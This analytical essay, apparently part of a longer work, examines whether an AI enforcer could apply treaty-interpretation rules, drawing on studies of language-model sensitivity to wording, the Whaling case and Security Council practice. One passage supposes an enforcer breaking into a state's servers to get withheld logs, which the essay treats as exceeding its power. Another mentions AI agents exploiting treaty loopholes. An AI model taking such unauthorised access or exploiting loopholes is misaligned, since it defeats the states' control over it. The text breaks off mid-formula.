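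Purushothama and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had already judged whether the policies in these scenarios covered a loss. The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, keeping the facts and the disputed term the same. Some wordings reversed the order of the options, some had the model agree or disagree with a statement, and some added a "not".

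Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine wordings of the question. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when the question was in its simplest form, so their answers apparently did not depend on the facts.

The headline figure of nine makes models look worse than they are. Fourteen of the 15 were openly available models, many of them small and some not trained to follow instructions. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some wordings would also confuse people, such as one asking whether they disagree that someone is not covered. The human participants did not have to answer all nine. Still, Purushothama and colleagues found unanimity in only a third of cases after dropping the four most disruptive wordings.

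In a follow-up, Dawson Petersen and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5, was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

### Matching human answers

In the insurance study, GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With GPT-4's best wording, a straight-line fit to its scores accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.60). It predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of scenarios, but only after the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

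GPT-4 made one of its errors in a case about a sculptor who fills a bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

Eric Martínez found similar numbers using real American cases but drew a more favourable conclusion. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of items, and on 83 per cent of those with a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that models can track lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Both points are reasonable. A model that matches judges at guessing what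 the public thinks may be useful, but if judges guess poorly, the model is inaccurate too.

The most favourable result comes from Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, which simulated Tobia's vehicle survey with GPT-4o. Kruse created AI agents with realistic demographic profiles to stand in for the 2,835 participants, and found no statistically significant difference between their answers and the human ones. The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

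D = the maximum over x of |F(x) for people − F(x) for the model|,

where F(x) is the share of answers at or below x. The p-value was 0.915. If both sets of answers had come from the same distribution, a gap at least as large as the observed one would therefore have appeared 91.5 per cent of the time.

This does not prove that the two distributions are the same. With n data points on each side, a gap becomes significant at the usual 5 per cent level when it reaches about 1.36 × √(2/n). For n = 25 that is nearly 40 percentage points, so the test could miss a very large difference. For n = 2,835 it is less than 4 points, and a non-significant result would be much more informative. To show equivalence, a researcher would state in advance the largest difference that does not matter and check that the data rule out anything bigger. Kruse discusses another concern, that GPT-4o's training data may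 have included the results of Tobia's study, which appeared in 2020.

Simulated respondents may also agree with one another too much. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, not about what words mean. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less, and they leaned towards governments and corporations. If answers in simulated surveys about words also vary too little, contested terms would look settled, and an enforcer would be most confident in some of the cases where it should hold back.

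### Instability and the missing population

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) separates two objections that critics often treat as one. The first is a reliability gap: if small changes to the question or the settings reverse the answer, asking a chatbot once is like surveying one person with questions made up on the spot. The second is an epistemic gap: even a perfectly stable method may measure the wrong thing. For example, a careful poll of breakfast-cereal buyers would show how hot they believe the sun is, but not its actual temperature.

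Waldon and colleagues give reasons to suspect that chatbots measure the wrong thing. They argue that the training text is not a fair sample of natural language use. Developers then adjust the chatbot using curated examples and ratings of which replies people prefer, which does not directly reward accurate statements about usage. A model that uses a word well may still be poor at describing how people use it. When someone asks it for a definition, it may draw on what people have written about the word in dictionaries and online forums. Waldon and colleagues also showed that very slight changes to questions like Newsom's could produce opposite answers. They would still let judges use a chatbot to find overlooked arguments.

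Arbel and Hoffman answer the epistemic objection with an experiment in which each question has a correct answer. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time, and language models 88 per cent.

The result is impressive, but the experiment tests what the parties to a particular deal probably agreed rather than the ordinary meaning of their words. The models' success may also depend on there being many similar deals. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of it came from general expectations about such contracts. Accuracy fell to around 60 per cent where the parties had chosen something unusual. Few treaties would closely resemble an early treaty on AI, and the states might have bargained hardest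 over its unusual terms.

Arbel and Hoffman concede that their method may fail when the parties do not belong to the majority linguistic community. One of their examples is a Swiss buyer and a New York seller who disagreed about whether "chicken" included old stewing hens. The parties to a treaty are very often outside the majority linguistic community too.

Better models will probably reduce instability further, because it is an engineering problem, but they can't settle which population of speakers to use. Even a model that simulated any group of speakers exactly would give different figures for engineers, the public and military lawyers when asked about the stolen grid plans. The enforcer would still need someone to choose the group. American judges have at least a rough answer, since they look to ordinary speakers of American English, but states would have to negotiate one.

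### From American insurance policies to treaties

Nearly all these experiments concern American domestic law in English. Their findings about sensitivity to phrasing probably carry over to treaties, because the sensitivity comes from the models and not from insurance law. The incentive to exploit it might also be greater in treaty disputes. If a government could choose how to phrase the question, it could try different wordings until it got the answer it wanted, and so could its opponent.

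The figures for agreement with people do not apply to treaty interpretation, because they measure agreement with residents of the United States. The insurance questions also differ from the legal test, because they involved a judgment based only on how ordinary speakers would understand one word, whereas Article 31(1) also requires considering the context and the treaty's purpose. Researchers have separately tested whether models can follow a whole legal method.

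Treaties also involve other languages. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment by Shabnam Behzad and colleagues in English, German, Russian, Ukrainian and Korean. The researchers asked models which of two sentences was grammatical, and varied the language of the question separately from that of the sentences. The models' judgments depended heavily on the language of the question. The experiment tested grammar, not meaning, but the result suggests that two states could ask the same model about the same clause, each in its own language, and get different answers.

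### The four tests

Ordinary meaning depends on how people use words, which varies between groups and changes over time. A machine therefore can't apply the rule from the treaty's text alone unless the parties specify whose usage counts and at what date.

Whether the ordinary-meaning step is decidable depends on the term. Concluding that a bus is a vehicle requires no contested choice, but to identify the "main channel" of the Chobe, the Court had to choose the criteria and the state of the river at which to apply them. Parties seldom need an enforcer for easy cases like the bus, so the cases that reach one will more often resemble the Chobe dispute.

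Machines could improve most on reproducibility. The parties could agree on one model and fix the question and settings, much as Kruse's bot uses a locked prompt. That would make the answer repeatable, but the test requires agreement between systems that different parties have built separately. Arbel and Hoffman found that models from different developers converged when predicting contract terms. This is encouraging, though familiar kinds of contracts are an easier case than a new treaty. For now, the step passes the test for clear terms but not for contested ones.

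The step also fails the test of weight, because Article 31 does not rank ordinary meaning against purpose or later practice. A special meaning takes precedence over the ordinary one, but the interpreter must still judge how much proof it needs.

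## Context, object and purpose, and good faith

Article 31(1) requires an interpreter to act in good faith and to consider a word's context and the treaty's object and purpose, as well as the word's normal use. In the invented treaty on power grids, normal usage left it unclear whether copying a neighbour's grid plans was an "attack". The rest of the treaty might settle the point, and a machine can read it very quickly.

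### What counts as context

Article 31(2) defines "context" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Besides the treaty's own text, preamble and annexes, it covers only documents connected with the treaty's conclusion that all the parties made or accepted. A joint statement that the parties sign ten years later may matter a great deal, but it counts as a later agreement under Article 31(3), not as context. The political mood of the time is not context either, though an interpreter may be able to use evidence of it under Article 32 as part of the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. Sorel and Boré Eveno find that practice does not always distinguish context from circumstances, and that "context" sometimes means little more than the spirit in which the parties agreed to a provision.

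Courts have been fairly strict about which accompanying documents count as context. In the 1994 dispute between Libya and Chad, the International Court of Justice interpreted a 1955 treaty between France and Libya with the help of a convention of good neighbourliness the two had concluded at the same time. In 2002, in a dispute between Indonesia and Malaysia over two small islands, Indonesia relied on Dutch documents from the period of an 1891 treaty. The Court regarded them as internal papers of the Dutch government and refused to treat them as context. In the online betting case, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body criticised the panel for accepting documents as context too easily.

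An accompanying document can help fill a gap in a treaty. The barrister Cameron Miles, in *Implied Terms in Treaties*, discusses two declarations that settled the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States in January 1981. One committed the United States to terminate its nationals' lawsuits against Iran in American courts, but set no deadline. Iran argued that the duty took effect at once. The tribunal that the two states had created for their claims noted that the other declaration, made the same day, allowed six to nine months for negotiated settlements, and held that a similar period was reasonable for ending the lawsuits.

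Much of this work is retrieval, which machines do well. A model can read an entire long treaty and list every use of a word in seconds. Accompanying instruments are harder to collect because the machine needs evidence that the other parties accepted them, which may be only their silence at a signing ceremony. The parties could avoid this difficulty by attaching a closed list of documents to the treaty.

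A program can find a relevant passage more easily than it can decide what the passage implies. Suppose the grid treaty requires states to report any "destructive attack" within 24 hours. The phrase suggests that some attacks are not destructive, which favours the broad reading. But drafters often add needless adjectives, and another article, on compensation for "the damage an attack has caused", might suggest that every attack causes damage. Two competent programs could retrieve both articles and still interpret them differently.

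### Two purposes in one preamble

The Convention does not define object and purpose or specify where to find it. Courts usually begin with the preamble, where the parties give their reasons for making the treaty. They also look at the title, the main obligations and the institutions the treaty creates. A language model can summarise all of these, but many treaties have more than one purpose.

One example is the 1946 whaling convention, which was at issue in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Its preamble recognises an interest in safeguarding whales for future generations. It also states that larger stocks will permit larger catches, and gives the "orderly development of the whaling industry" as a goal. The catch limits are in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission, with one member from each party, can amend by a three-quarters majority.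 An amendment does not bind a state that objects to it.

In 1982 the Commission adopted a moratorium that set commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986. In the first season after the moratorium began to bind it, Japan started killing minke whales in the Antarctic under a research programme. In 2005 it replaced this programme with a larger one, JARPA II, which aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan relied on Article VIII, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling that meets the article's terms is exempt from the rest of the convention.

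Australia took Japan to the Court in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Australia emphasised conservation and argued that Article VIII, as an exception to it, should be read narrowly. Japan emphasised sustainable exploitation and pointed to states' freedom under customary law to hunt whales. The Court found both purposes in the preamble and held that they justified neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading, so the convention's purpose did not settle what the exception meant. The Court added that research under Article VIII could have an aim unconnected with either purpose.

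Australia also relied on the Commission's resolutions, which are non-binding recommendations. It argued that they amounted to later agreement or practice under Article 31(3), and that they allowed killing only where non-lethal methods would not work. The Court replied that many resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish the parties' agreement on what the convention meant. Others had passed by consensus, but these only asked states to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible. Japan still had to give such requests due regard because it had a duty to cooperate with the Commission. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied the alternatives.

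The case depended on the words "for purposes of". The Court asked whether the design and implementation of JARPA II were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It declined to define scientific research, and it treated the private motives of officials as irrelevant. The Court found that, by Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small for the planned research. Japan had not fully explained why it needed 850 minke whales a year, and in all but one season it had caught far fewer. It had taken no humpbacks. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II.

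Purpose did help the Court with a smaller question. Two of the three prohibitions that Australia invoked mention only "commercial" whaling, so they might not have covered a hunt that was neither research nor commerce. The Court read the prohibitions as covering all whaling except research under Article VIII and aboriginal subsistence hunting, since a gap would have undermined the convention's object and purpose. The two purposes did not conflict here, because unregulated hunting threatens both the whales and an orderly industry.

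Several judges viewed the convention's purpose differently. Cançado Trindade (*Separate Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*) voted with the majority but put conservation ahead of the whaling industry and read Article VIII restrictively. He pointed out that many parties to the convention had no such industry to develop. Yusuf (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, 2014) thought the Court should have assessed how recent amendments had affected the purpose. The majority had said that amendments and recommendations could emphasise one objective or the other but could not alter the purpose. Owada (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, 2014) disagreed with the majority about the basic character of the convention. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, he stressed that a majority in the Commission cannot bind a state except through a mechanism of consent.

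These judges had the same documents, and the convention has only one authentic text, in English. Better retrieval would not have brought them together.

### How broadly to state a purpose, and how far to pursue it

Even when a treaty has a single purpose, an interpreter must choose how broadly to describe it. The purpose of the grid treaty could be to prevent damage to power grids, to keep foreign agents out of them, or to preserve trust between neighbours. Each is a fair summary of a preamble about protecting the grids from interference. Copying the plans is compatible with preventing damage but not with keeping foreign agents out. Whether it is compatible with preserving trust may depend on whether the neighbour finds out.

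A treaty's purpose does not settle how far to pursue it. A permanent ban on all whaling would conserve more whales than any quota, but the states that negotiated the 1946 whaling convention agreed on adjustable limits with an exception for research. Those compromises are as much a part of the treaty as its preamble. A program that always chose the reading that best served conservation would gradually narrow the exception until it had no effect, though each step might look reasonable on its own.

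### Effectiveness and its limit

Under the principle of effectiveness, an interpreter should prefer a reading that lets the treaty work. In its narrow form, the principle rules out readings that leave a term without effect. In a broader form, it would give every treaty the greatest possible effect. Sir Humphrey Waldock included an article on effectiveness in his 1964 draft, but the International Law Commission dropped it. Miles explains that members thought the duty of good faith already covered the principle and were wary of the broader form. He concludes that the narrow form survives in Article 31(1). It also has a secondary use in choosing between two equally open readings.

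The principle does not allow an interpreter to rewrite the treaty. The International Court of Justice applied this limit in 1950 to the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The treaties sent disputes to three-member commissions. Each side was to appoint one member, and the UN Secretary-General would choose the third if the sides could not agree on one. The three governments refused to appoint anybody. The Court advised that they had a duty to do so, and they still refused. The Court then declined to give the Secretary-General a further power to get around the refusal, because the parties could easily have written one into the treaties but had not.

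An AI enforcer could easily face the same problem. Suppose a treaty requires each party to hand over its agents' activity logs, and one party refuses. The enforcer cannot check compliance without the logs, and breaking into the party's servers to get them would serve the treaty's purpose. Under the Court's approach, the enforcer may find that the refusal is a breach but may not give itself the power to break in.

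### Terms that nobody wrote down

The duty to appoint commissioners was an implied term, one that the interpreter finds in the treaty although no words state it. Miles distinguishes such terms from the small inferences that readers make automatically. For example, the Court's Statute allows a state to choose a judge if the bench includes none of its nationality, and every lawyer reads this as "only if". He counts that inference as part of the express term. An implied term takes more work because the interpreter has to fill a real gap in the text.

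His method begins with the express terms, because the interpreter must know what a treaty covers to tell where it is silent. The interpreter then presumes that the silence should remain, and fills it only if doing so is necessary, not merely useful. The new term may not contradict an express one, impose more than is needed to fill the gap, or introduce the interpreter's own policy preferences.

The 1948 Genocide Convention clearly meets this test. It obliges states to prevent and punish genocide but doesn't expressly ban them from committing it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide necessarily implied such a ban, because it would be paradoxical if states had to prevent genocide but were free to commit it.

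A 1978 arbitration between France and the United States was harder. Their aviation treaty let airlines transfer passengers between aircraft at certain points in the two countries' territory. An American airline wanted to switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. Most of the arbitrators found an implied right to change planes in third countries. Paul Reuter dissented because he thought the negotiators had noticed the question and left it open when they could not agree. Miles thinks Reuter was right.

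A program can detect that a treaty does not mention a case. It usually cannot tell from the text whether the negotiators forgot the case, thought the answer obvious or failed to reach a deal, and only the first two favour an implied term. Miles also lets the threshold of necessity vary with the treaty. He would imply terms less readily into a narrow technical agreement than into one meant to be comprehensive, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A treaty on AI could well combine a technical annex on chips with very broad safety duties, and it is unclear which threshold would apply. Miles accepts that the final judgment is personal to the interpreter.

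### Good faith without a mind

The best reply to the objection that software has no state of mind is that good faith in treaty law is largely an objective standard of conduct. The objection assumes that good faith means honesty, as it does in everyday speech. Nobody can inspect a judge's state of mind either, but other people can check whether the judge's reading respects the treaty's words, gives every term some effect and avoids defeating the treaty's purpose. The Iran–United States tribunal relied on good faith to find that the Americans had a reasonable time to end the lawsuits, without asking whether anyone was sincere. The Whaling judgment also supports this view, although its test concerned the granting of permits and not Article 31. Japan first argued that the Court could intervene only if Japan's decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. By the end of the hearings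 Japan had largely accepted an objective test, and the Court adopted one.

Sorel and Boré Eveno add that good faith applies above all to the parties to a treaty, whereas effectiveness comes from the judge's method. If they are right, the objection matters less for an AI enforcer than for the governments that appear before it.

This reply makes a machine eligible to interpret treaties, but it helps a programmer less, because someone still has to decide what is reasonable. In the whaling case, thirteen judges found that Japan had met its duty to submit its research plan for review. Judge Bhandari was one of three who disagreed. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, he read the duty to cooperate broadly and in light of its purpose, so that formal compliance was not enough.

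Engineers can at least test a machine for impartiality, which is one part of good faith. They can submit a dispute, resubmit it with the parties' names and roles exchanged, and see whether the machine's reading of the treaty changes. This test suits a machine better than a human judge, who would remember the first hearing. Passing it would not show that the reading was correct, since the machine could misread the treaty in the same way both times.

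### The best reading or a defensible one

Article 31 gives the same instructions to a government's agent and to a judge. The agent, like the government's lawyers, may look for a defensible reading that suits its own side, whereas the judge is supposed to look for the best reading.

Suppose a state's agent acts whenever the readings that permit an action carry at least 30 per cent of the weight, while the enforcer adopts whichever side has more than half. The agent will then regularly take actions that the enforcer condemns, because the permissive readings carry between 30 and 50 per cent. If the enforcer used the agent's threshold, none of these actions would count as a breach. Each party would also have a reason to produce arguments that raised a convenient reading to 30 per cent. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the exploitation of loopholes, whether or not a state has ordered it, among the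 main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

An enforcer should therefore apply the best reading, but it need not second-guess every decision a state makes. The International Court of Justice decided for itself what Article VIII meant, and held that the answer could not depend simply on Japan's perception. But it asked only whether Japan's scientific choices were reasonable, not whether they were the best available. An enforcer could likewise interpret the words itself and allow the parties some latitude where the treaty leaves a choice to them.

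Penalties could follow a more lenient rule than findings. The enforcer might announce the best reading for the future but punish only conduct that no defensible reading allowed. This would protect a government that had made an honest mistake about an unclear clause, but it would also let a cynical one exploit each unclear clause once. The Vienna rules do not deal with penalties, so the parties would have to write such a rule into their treaty.

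### Scores on the four tests

| Element | Inputs identified | Test decidable | Result reproducible | Weight fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Mostly. Disputes can arise over which accompanying instruments the parties accepted. | Yes for finding passages, often no for drawing inferences from them. | Probably for retrieval, less so for inferences. | No |
| Object and purpose | Mostly. Judges disagree about whether later amendments count. | Only where every plausible statement of the purpose points the same way. | No. Judges with the same documents ranked the purposes differently. | No |
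| Good faith | No. It has no separate list of materials. | In clear cases, such as a reading that empties a term of meaning. | In part. Engineers can test for bias between the parties. | In part. It bars rewriting the text but does not rank the remaining readings. |

Context comes closest to a rule that a machine could apply, and it would come closer if the parties agreed on a closed list of the documents that count as context. A list of aims would help less with object and purpose, because the parties would also have to rank the aims, and when a treaty has two aims, it is often because the negotiators could not agree on one.

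## Later agreements, later practice and other rules of international law

Article 31(3) requires the interpreter to look outside the treaty, to later agreements, later practice and other rules of international law. Sorel and Boré Eveno call this material the treaty's external context. It could quickly settle the case of the copied grid plans. If all the parties had jointly stated that copying a neighbour's plans is an "attack", few people would still ask how engineers use the word. The evidence is seldom so clear, though, and a machine might have to search every party's records for it over the whole life of the treaty.

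### Agreements after the treaty

The fullest guidance comes from the International Law Commission's conclusions, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution in December 2018. They are not binding, but courts and governments can draw on them and their long commentary.

A subsequent agreement requires a deliberate common act by all the parties, according to the International Law Commission (2018). An exchange of letters is enough. The agreement need not be binding or take a particular form, and the parties need not publish it or register it with the United Nations, but it must concern the treaty's interpretation or application. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal applied this last requirement strictly in 1999, when a litigant relied on an immigration booklet presented as reflecting the "common view" of the British and Chinese sides of a joint body. The court did not accept that the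 booklet's purpose was to interpret or apply the two countries' declaration on Hong Kong.

The parties' separate acts may also establish an agreement without a common act, and Article 31(3)(b) calls such acts subsequent practice. In 2008 a tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement examined unilateral actions by the three member states. It found too little evidence of a subsequent agreement, but held that the same evidence established their agreement through practice. The Commission gives subsequent agreements and subsequent practice the same status as evidence, so a machine that mislabelled one as the other would often do no harm.

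How much an agreement counts is less clear. Villiger thinks that a meaning all the parties accept becomes binding. The International Law Commission calls such agreements "authentic" evidence of what the parties understand the treaty to mean, but points out that Article 31(3) only requires the interpreter to take them into account. In 2016, the tribunal in an investment dispute between the Renco Group and Peru relied on the same wording and held that the views of the two states that had signed the treaty did not bind it.

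That may be a sensible rule where a private investor could lose a claim because two governments changed their minds, but it would be a strange one for an AI enforcer. States would hardly accept a machine that weighed their joint statement against the preamble and followed the preamble. They can prevent this by making their agreed interpretations binding, as the North American agreement did for its investment tribunals.

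### What counts as practice, and whose conduct

Practice can be almost any official conduct in applying the treaty, including a statute, a court judgment, a statement at a conference or a failure to act. The International Law Commission adds that the conduct must be in good faith, which excludes manifest misapplications of the treaty but not honest mistakes. A machine would therefore need some idea of what the treaty means before it could decide which conduct to use as evidence of that meaning. Human interpreters have the same problem, but they can usually overcome it because the worst breaches are obvious.

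The reason for a state's conduct also matters. In 1981 the United States wrote to Iran that it would not approve the export of certain military equipment but would reimburse Iran for the cost as far as possible. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal treated this as practice supporting an implied duty to compensate Iran under the treaty that ended the hostage crisis. Judge Holtzmann, dissenting, saw no evidence that the treaty had motivated the United States, which he thought might equally have been acknowledging a debt under a contract. A machine would find the promise in the letter, but not why the United States made it.

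An official's rank matters less than the official's role in applying the treaty. Tribunals have considered the habits of customs officers in Morocco, a letter from the Bank of England and the French tax administration's treatment of pensions. Such conduct can count as later practice if it is sufficiently unequivocal and the government can be expected to know about it and does not contradict it within a reasonable time. In the pensions case, the French government had contradicted its tax officials, and the arbitrators followed the government's position.

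Private conduct generally does not count as later practice. When Iran's central bank and several American banks negotiated settlements after the hostage crisis, the Claims Tribunal attributed the central bank's practice to Iran but refused to attribute the American banks' practice to the United States. A private body can still contribute to practice if a state has given it public authority. Campaign groups and international organisations can also collect evidence of what states do. The International Law Commission mentions a monitor that tracks compliance with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but warns that such groups may have their own aims.

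Namibia's claim to Kasikili/Sedudu Island depended partly on the conduct of private people, members of the Masubia tribe from the Namibian side of the Chobe, who had regularly used the island, including for farming. The International Court of Justice held that this use could count as later practice only if the authorities on the Namibian side had believed that the boundary followed the southern channel, and the authorities on the other side had been fully aware of that belief and accepted it. Namibia did not establish this.

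### When silence is acceptance

Not every party has to take part in a practice. A party can accept it by staying silent, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and it is hard to know when they do.

Argentina and Chile both claimed several islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, under an 1881 boundary treaty. Chile had exercised authority over the islands, and Argentina had not protested. In 1977 the arbitrators found that Chile's acts were public and well known to Argentina, and could only have been based on the treaty. Argentina's silence therefore tended to confirm Chile's reading. The arbitrators held that Argentina still needed to react to Chile's acts, even though it had published maps showing a different boundary.

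The International Court of Justice gave Cameroon's silence much less weight in 2002. Nigeria had organised schools, health care and policing in a part of Lake Chad to which Cameroon already held title. The Court asked whether Cameroon had acquiesced in giving up that title, which is a demanding test. According to the International Law Commission, the judgment suggests a strong presumption against treating silence as acceptance of conduct that contradicts a boundary fixed by treaty.

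These decisions are compatible because Chile's acts fitted a possible reading of an unclear treaty, whereas Nigeria's contradicted an established boundary. To apply this distinction, a program would have to do more than count protests. It would first have to judge how clear the treaty was, and then whether a government in that position would normally have objected.

Sometimes the evidence is that states said nothing. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered whether treaties against poisonous weapons also banned nuclear weapons. States had not treated the treaties as banning them, and the Court took this as an indication that the treaties did not apply. To draw the same inference, a machine would need to know that no statements to the contrary existed, not just that its search had found none.

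### Practice that falls short of agreement

Article 31(3)(b) gives later practice its authority because such practice can show what all the parties understand the treaty to mean. If practice followed by only some parties had the same authority, those parties could change the obligations of the rest. Such practice therefore falls under Article 32, where its use is optional and it normally carries less weight. In the Kasikili/Sedudu case, for example, one side had commissioned a technical expert's report on the river and kept it internal. The report could not establish an agreement with a government that had never seen it, but the Court still used the report to support conclusions it had reached by other means.

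Tribunals disagree about how complete the agreement has to be. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights described a practice among its member states as "uniform and consistent" even though two of them were possible exceptions. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel was much stricter in a dispute about how the United States calculated anti-dumping duties. The European Communities referred to 76 members that used a different method. The panel replied that even conclusive proof of this would show only that a considerable number of members used that method, and it noted that another member had argued against the European position.

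Two states may apply a treaty differently and still agree on what it means, because both understand it to leave them a choice. Conversely, states may act alike for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Many governments protect people who fall outside the Refugee Convention without regarding themselves as applying it. A program that looked only for matching behaviour would get both cases wrong.

Even when practice establishes agreement, its weight varies. The International Law Commission lists as factors how clear and specific the practice is, and whether and how the parties repeat it. A single act can be enough if it shows that the parties agree, while "technical or unmindful repetition" may add little. The Commission gives no formula for combining these factors.

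### Abstentions in the Security Council

Later practice can give a treaty a meaning far from its apparent one, as a long practice in the United Nations Security Council shows. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes for most decisions, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A first-time reader would probably conclude that all five permanent members must vote yes. The context seems to support this, since the Charter's rule for the General Assembly counts only members "present and voting", and Article 27 contains no such phrase. Yet from its early years the Council treated resolutions as adopted even when a permanent member abstained.

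South Africa challenged this after the Council asked for legal advice about its continued presence in Namibia. It argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually known as the Namibia opinion. The Court relied on rulings by the Council's presidents and on the positions of its members, especially the permanent ones, over many years. They had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution. A permanent member that wanted to block one could vote no. The practice had continued unchanged after states amended Article 27 in 1965, and the UN's members had generally accepted it.

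The International Court of Justice's reasoning is close to what Article 31(3)(b) requires, because it combines consistent conduct, awareness and general acceptance. But the Court did not present it as an application of that article. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force, and the Court referred to a general practice of the organisation, not to an agreement among the parties to the Charter.

A machine could have found the relevant evidence fairly easily, since the Council keeps official records of its meetings and votes. It would have had more trouble deciding when the practice became established, because neither the Charter nor the Convention specifies how many abstentions are enough. A program might have classified the practice as an irregularity after the third abstention and as law after the hundredth.

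It would also have had to decide whether the practice interpreted the Charter or amended it. Some scholars read the opinion as implying that practice had modified Article 27(3). The International Law Commission presumes that states intend their practice to interpret a treaty rather than amend it, and notes that states and courts have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice. World Trade Organization judges have refused to let practice modify an obligation. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found strong indications in 2010 that member states had removed its convention's express permission for the death penalty, partly because all but two had signed a protocol abolishing the penalty.

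The distinction matters because an enforcer would probably have authority only to interpret the treaty. To stay within that authority, it would need to know how broadly the treaty's words can be read, and the Security Council's practice suggests that they can be read very broadly.

### Other rules of international law

Article 31(3)(c) requires the interpreter to take account of any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. Lawyers call this systemic integration. It assumes that states make each treaty with existing law in mind and do not normally mean to contradict it.

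The best-known example is the Oil Platforms case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2003. American forces had attacked Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. Iran argued that the attacks breached the freedom of commerce that the two countries had promised each other in a 1955 treaty of friendship. The United States relied on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The Court had jurisdiction only over the treaty, which did not set out the law on the use of force.

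The Court used Article 31(3)(c) to read the exception together with that law. It did not believe the parties had meant the exception to cover an unlawful use of force, so it asked whether the attacks met the conditions for self-defence, and found that they did not. Iran still lost its claim because the platforms were not supplying any oil trade between the two countries when they were attacked, so the United States had not interfered with the commerce that the treaty protected.

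Judge Higgins objected that the Court had brought in the whole law on the use of force and paid too little attention to the words of the exception. Her objection has some merit, since "necessary" and "essential" could have supported a test of their own. But it would be odd if a treaty of friendship allowed attacks that the UN Charter forbids. Article 31(3)(c) supports bringing in the outside rule but does not specify how far that rule may displace the treaty's own wording.

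Oil Platforms involved two states and rules that applied to both. When a treaty has more parties, the meaning of "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) becomes important. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on a dispute about European restrictions on genetically modified products. The European Communities relied on two environmental treaties, neither of which the United States had ratified. The panel read "the parties" as all the parties to the treaty under interpretation, which meant every member of the World Trade Organization. It therefore would not use the environmental treaties under Article 31(3)(c), although it accepted that such treaties might help establish the ordinary meaning of a word, much as a dictionary does.

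A study group of the International Law Commission, led by Martti Koskenniemi, criticised this reading in the same year. Two large treaties almost never have the same members, so the panel's approach would stop interpreters from reading most of them together. The group preferred to ask whether the states in the dispute had accepted the outside treaty. It acknowledged that, under this approach, the same words might mean different things between different pairs of states, which is a greater problem when the treaty's obligations have to be uniform.

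Suppose the grid treaty has ten parties, and six of them have also ratified the 1977 protocol that defines an attack as an act of violence. The enforcer could not use that definition under Article 31(3)(c) in any dispute if it followed the panel's approach, but the study group's approach would allow it in disputes between any two of the six. Both states have ratified the protocol in 15 of the 45 possible pairs of parties, so under the study group's approach, copying the plans might be lawful within those 15 pairs and a breach in the other 30. A government can manage such differences in its relations with particular neighbours, but an enforcer that controls a single shared facility may find it much harder, because it has to decide whether to suspend a state's access altogether.

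### Finding the evidence and inferring agreement

To use later agreements and practice, a machine would have to find the evidence, authenticate it, attribute it to a state and infer from it what the parties agreed. A model can search legislation and diplomatic statements in many languages, including those of states whose practice foreign lawyers seldom examine, but it cannot search material that is not online. The parties need not publish an agreement, so a confidential exchange of letters could settle the meaning of a clause and the machine would have no way to find it. States with well-funded archives would also appear to have more practice than states without them.

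Authentication is partly technical. A digital signature can show that a foreign ministry issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement was a considered view of the treaty, a draft, or a remark by an official whom the minister later corrected.

Inferring agreement becomes harder as the number of parties grows. Suppose a machine identifies each state's position correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets every position right is then

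P(all correct) = 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of parties.

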